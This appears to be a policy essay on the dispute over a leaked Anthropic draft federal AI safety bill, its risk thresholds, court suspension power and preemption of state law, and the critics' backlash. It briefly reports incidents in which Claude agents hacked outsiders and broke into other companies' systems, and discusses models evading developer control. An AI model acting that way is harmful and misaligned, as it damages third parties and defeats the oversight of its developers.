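Anthropic had also been showing congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company said the bill contained the proposals it had advocated since publishing its Advanced AI Framework in June. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found the 37-page draft unfinished, with an empty findings section, three possible titles and blanks for the penalties. The text was last edited on 29 September, the day of the White House accord.

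Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's control.

Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, initially for 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

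Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California's SB 53, which uses them to identify the risks that companies must plan for and report. The federal draft used them to decide when the government could act at all, and a threshold that is reasonable for planning and reporting may be much too high for an emergency power.

The words "foreseeable" and "imminent" might restrict the government even more than the numbers. If a model had a 1 percent chance of helping somebody kill a million people (invented figures), the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, or 200 times the draft's threshold. But a judge could reasonably decide that an event with a 1 percent chance of happening is not imminent. The evaluation schedule leaves another gap, because if a model became dangerous the day after an evaluation and nothing went visibly wrong, nearly six months could pass before an evaluator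 had to look again.

The draft was stricter than state law in at least one respect. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also compares the draft favourably with the FRONTIER Act on some points.

| Issue | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
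|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards or hold a licence | Certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| State laws on child safety | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Company security, escaped models, automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Critics focused on the first two rows. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators who need no licence would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that the bill would require the court to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. He thought the bill would probably make it even harder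 to get a court order against a dangerous model.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argued that the bill's flaws would matter more over time. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states would have lost the power to do so, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. In the terms of the tobacco and climate disputes, the bill would have removed the critics' fallback. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

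The FRONTIER Act would override much of the same state law as Anthropic's draft, and a safety group had judged the act's predecessor too weak in June. By October, advocates were using the act as the standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Hashim attributes this to a change in the politics, after a summer of incidents made stronger laws possible. Anthropic's draft might have looked fairly ordinary in June. Either the company was slow to notice that its allies now wanted more, or it noticed and circulated the draft anyway.

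### The argument over who may stop a model

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within three days of the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino said the company had turned its framework into legal language because policymakers asked what that might look like, and had shared the result with a small number of offices. He said the draft left out some newer ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing, because the company had not worked out whether or how to write them into law.

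He promised to revise the wording on preemption, which he called "not precise enough", to make clear that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to re-examine the risk thresholds. He conceded less on the court's role. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that officials never use it.

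The administration had restricted Anthropic's models in June, which gave the company particular reason to think about how the government might abuse its power. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. That may be right, but the company's fear has some basis, and LawAI shared some of it, because an administration that can halt any model without persuading a judge can also threaten a company whose politics it dislikes.

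Mowshowitz accepts the danger of abuse but thinks officials must be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can never be undone. He also argues that Cimino's comparison with workplace safety supports this view. Under American workplace law, the government can ask a court to restrain an imminent danger and get a temporary order before the employer has a chance to respond. A similar rule for AI would keep a judge in the process and still allow a halt within hours.

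People who distrust the executive branch will still worry about a rule like that, while people who expect a catastrophe will think even an hour is too long. They disagree about which error is worse, and could settle it only by compromising on how quickly the company gets its hearing. The critics and the company both seem to have been close to such a compromise, and their anger was mostly about something else.

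Many advocates were angry that Anthropic had written the bill. Lawmakers who want to know how tough the rules can reasonably be might well ask the company that says it cares most about safety. If it asks for little, its request becomes a ceiling, and any group that wants more looks extreme. For this reason, Mowshowitz worried that the draft would become a "template or anchor." If OpenAI or Meta had written the same bill, lawmakers would have learned from it only what companies usually want.

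### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin extended the complaint from the bill to Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz summarises nine examples of conduct that Calvin found hard to reconcile with the company's call for a slowdown. Four concerned its rapid growth: an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, a statistic that Claude now led 26 percent of AI development tasks, and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research.

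Calvin also listed the February policy change and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considered weaker than the main policy and which had no binding rules for models used only inside the company. The other three examples, all concerning Washington, were the draft bill, the remark about second place after the accord, and Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back.

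Amodei gave a long public reply in late October. He praised Calvin's scrutiny and said a free society ought to criticise companies like his nearly every day. He agreed that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He said the chips, computing deals and research spending were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to the safety policies as necessary for flexibility.

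He then offered his own list of decisions from the same year that had cost the company money and, he thought, made the world safer:

- Support for SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular.
- Strict safeguards against the use of its models to make biological weapons.
- A delay to the release of Mythos.
- A clash with the Pentagon, support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.
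- Detailed public reports on its models, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The decisions are still better evidence of its motives than a mission statement, since a company that cared only about profit would not have made some of them.

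But most of the list shows that Anthropic will sometimes limit itself, while Calvin was asking whether it would accept limits that others could enforce. Its support for SB 53 bears most directly on that question. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor" in its strength. If his account is true, it rules out one explanation for why the bill lost its outside audits, which is that supporters dropped them to please Anthropic. The company could help prove his account by publishing the letters and suggested wording it sent to the bill's sponsor.

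### The race to the top

Amodei's main defence was Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the *race to the top*. The company tries to show that a company can develop AI responsibly and still succeed, so that its rivals feel pressure to match it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this works. When a new recruit says that a responsible practice attracted her to Anthropic, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

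He admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works better if Anthropic leads the field, because a leader has more influence over others, but leading also makes the whole field move faster. This explains the remark about second place and why many people who share his fears do not trust the company. The theory gives Anthropic a safety reason for every decision to build faster, so an outsider who sees it buying $500 billion of computing power cannot tell whether it is following the theory or just competing.

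The mechanism should also work in reverse. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because it leads, they may also copy its retreats, or at least feel less pressure to keep promises it has dropped. On Amodei's theory, the February change and the weaker compliance framework are therefore more damaging than they would be if nobody watched the company. A dated list of each company's commitments since 2023 would help test this. If other companies strengthened and weakened their promises soon after Anthropic did, the race would work in both directions. If their promises followed new laws or public scandals more closely, Anthropic's example would matter less than either Amodei or his critics suppose.

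Some advocates had moved from debating how well the strategy was working to rejecting inside work altogether. On 8 October, Transformer published an interview with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in AI, under a headline that quoted him urging people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. Calvin was still trying to get a better bill out of the insiders.

### The statement of 18 November

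The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and of quietly weakening its pledges. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners.

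Anger at Anthropic brought together people who had recently fallen out. The signers included Maxime Fournes and Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, and John Sherman, with whom the Center for AI Safety had earlier parted. The leaders of ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

Supporters of faster AI development, such as Guillaume Verdon, could sign *The MisAnthropic Statement* alongside safety researchers partly because its wording is vague. The signatories accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Safety researchers probably take this to mean that the company's bill was too weak, while opponents of regulation probably take it to mean that the bill was too strong and that Anthropic wanted it to burden smaller competitors.

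A legislator who read the statement would learn that many eminent people distrust Anthropic, but not what they want her to vote for. The signatories all criticized the same company but had no common demand, unlike the AIDS activists and drug companies who lobbied together for public money. The statement could still have a more limited effect, by making it harder for Anthropic, or for a senator who relies on its advice, to present the company's position as that of everyone worried about AI.

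The views of people who did not sign are harder to know. The statement's website names no signatories from Encode, although Calvin had been among the draft's most prominent critics. It also names none from Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president also leads the election group that Anthropic helped to fund. Some groups may have agreed with the statement but feared to sign it because they need Anthropic's money, its cooperation on state bills or its staff's goodwill.

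Others may have thought it unfair or too vague, or not wanted to be associated with its other signers. Calvin could reasonably want to keep negotiating with people he had criticised. A missing signature looks the same in all these cases, and a group that was afraid to sign would probably be afraid to explain why. A researcher could learn something by conducting anonymous interviews or by checking whether groups with financial ties to Anthropic signed less often than similar groups without them. But even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the ties discouraged signing, since Anthropic presumably funds people who already agree with it.

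### The protest and the company's defence

On 19 November more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The protest was several times the size of September's rally against the AI race in the same city. Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, spoke to the crowd. Unlike the statement, the protest made a specific demand, which went further than anything in the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft.

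The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record. Investors bought despite the statement and the protest, though the effect of these on the share price is unknown. Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, so the critics told them little that was new.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its aim of building AI that puts safety and people at the centre, and repeated the argument about a race to the top. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

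An outside review gives both sides some support. In October the evaluation group METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to the company's safeguards. Anthropic could therefore fairly say that its current models were probably safe in this respect, and Adler could still fairly worry about the next ones. Whether Anthropic is a "safe company" depends partly on whether a person is thinking of its current models or future ones. It also depends on whether the standard is being safer than its rivals or being safe enough.

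### Did the criticism change any texts?

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with an outline for federal legislation. Together with Cimino's reply, it lets readers compare the company's position before and after its allies turned against it.

| Issue | September draft | After the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on evaluators and shutdown | Overridden | Cimino promised new wording that leaves states a role |
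| Harm needed to block a model | More than $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate, with no new figure |
| Who can block a model | A court, at Commerce's request | Cimino defended the court's role and offered more discussion |
| Evaluators | Assessments every 180 days | Amodei proposed evaluators embedded in companies |
| Speed of development | None of Amodei's ideas on pacing | Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement |

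The promise on state laws is the best evidence that the critics had an effect. It came within three days of the leak, addressed an objection they had just raised, and applied to wording the company had been circulating for weeks. No election, share sale or major accident in those three days explains it instead. Still, it was only a promise to revise a discussion draft, not a change in the law.

The last two changes are weaker evidence that the criticism had an effect, though they look more impressive. Amodei had already called for embedded evaluators and slower progress in September, a month before anyone outside Congress saw the draft, and Cimino said the company was still working out whether these ideas could become legal language. The company may have published the November outline anyway. The criticism might have sped it up or made it bolder, and internal drafts from early October would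 show how much.

In the November essay, Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This resembles the commitment the company dropped in February, but it specifies no measurement that would trigger a halt, so an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals were coolly received outside the company.

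There is little sign yet of influence on Congress. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, before the break, so the coalition's quarrel with Anthropic could not have shaped the bill's original text. Any House or Senate version written after October would be a better test, especially if it left stronger state laws in force. Sponsors who made that change would be rejecting a trade that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft had offered the industry. The evidence of influence would be stronger if they gave the critics' reasons.

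Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. A new version of the FRONTIER Act would let researchers compare two texts by the same authors, one written before the dispute and one after. Changes to the rules for evaluators, the power to stop a model or the states' role would each correspond to an objection that critics made in October. Vaguer changes, such as a larger budget for the Commerce Department, would be weak evidence of who had influenced whom.

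### Other explanations for the shift

Even a much stronger bill in 2027 would not prove that the break had helped, because the summer's security incidents had already changed the politics of AI. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress were demanding urgent action over the attack on Hugging Face. By then the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models, which it did not publish. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies' systems, so legislators had reason to be suspicious of the company even without hearing from its disappointed allies.

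Coxon's resignation is harder to classify. He belonged to the coalition's inside wing and left publicly, so his departure could count as part of the split. But it also revealed what a researcher inside the company believed, which might have had the same effect even if everyone else in the coalition had stayed on good terms with Anthropic. Attention had surged more than a month before the draft leaked.

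Every House seat was up for election on 3 November, after months of spending by groups for and against AI regulation. Members may have avoided a vote on preemption before then regardless of what Anthropic's critics said, and those who won re-election may have drawn conclusions about what voters wanted. The share sale also gave the company a reason to calm its critics in October and November, when bad publicity could have cost it billions of dollars. Its lawyers and bankers might have done as much as Calvin to make it willing to revise the bill.

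The evidence for each of these causes would look somewhat different. If the incidents drove a change in the law, the new provisions should deal mainly with containment, testing environments and cyberattacks, and legislators who took part in the hearings should lead the effort. If the elections drove it, members from close districts should change their positions most. If the break mattered, the provisions should follow the critics' objections to Anthropic's draft, and the offices that received the draft should be the ones that changed their minds. Cimino knows which offices received it, but the public does not.
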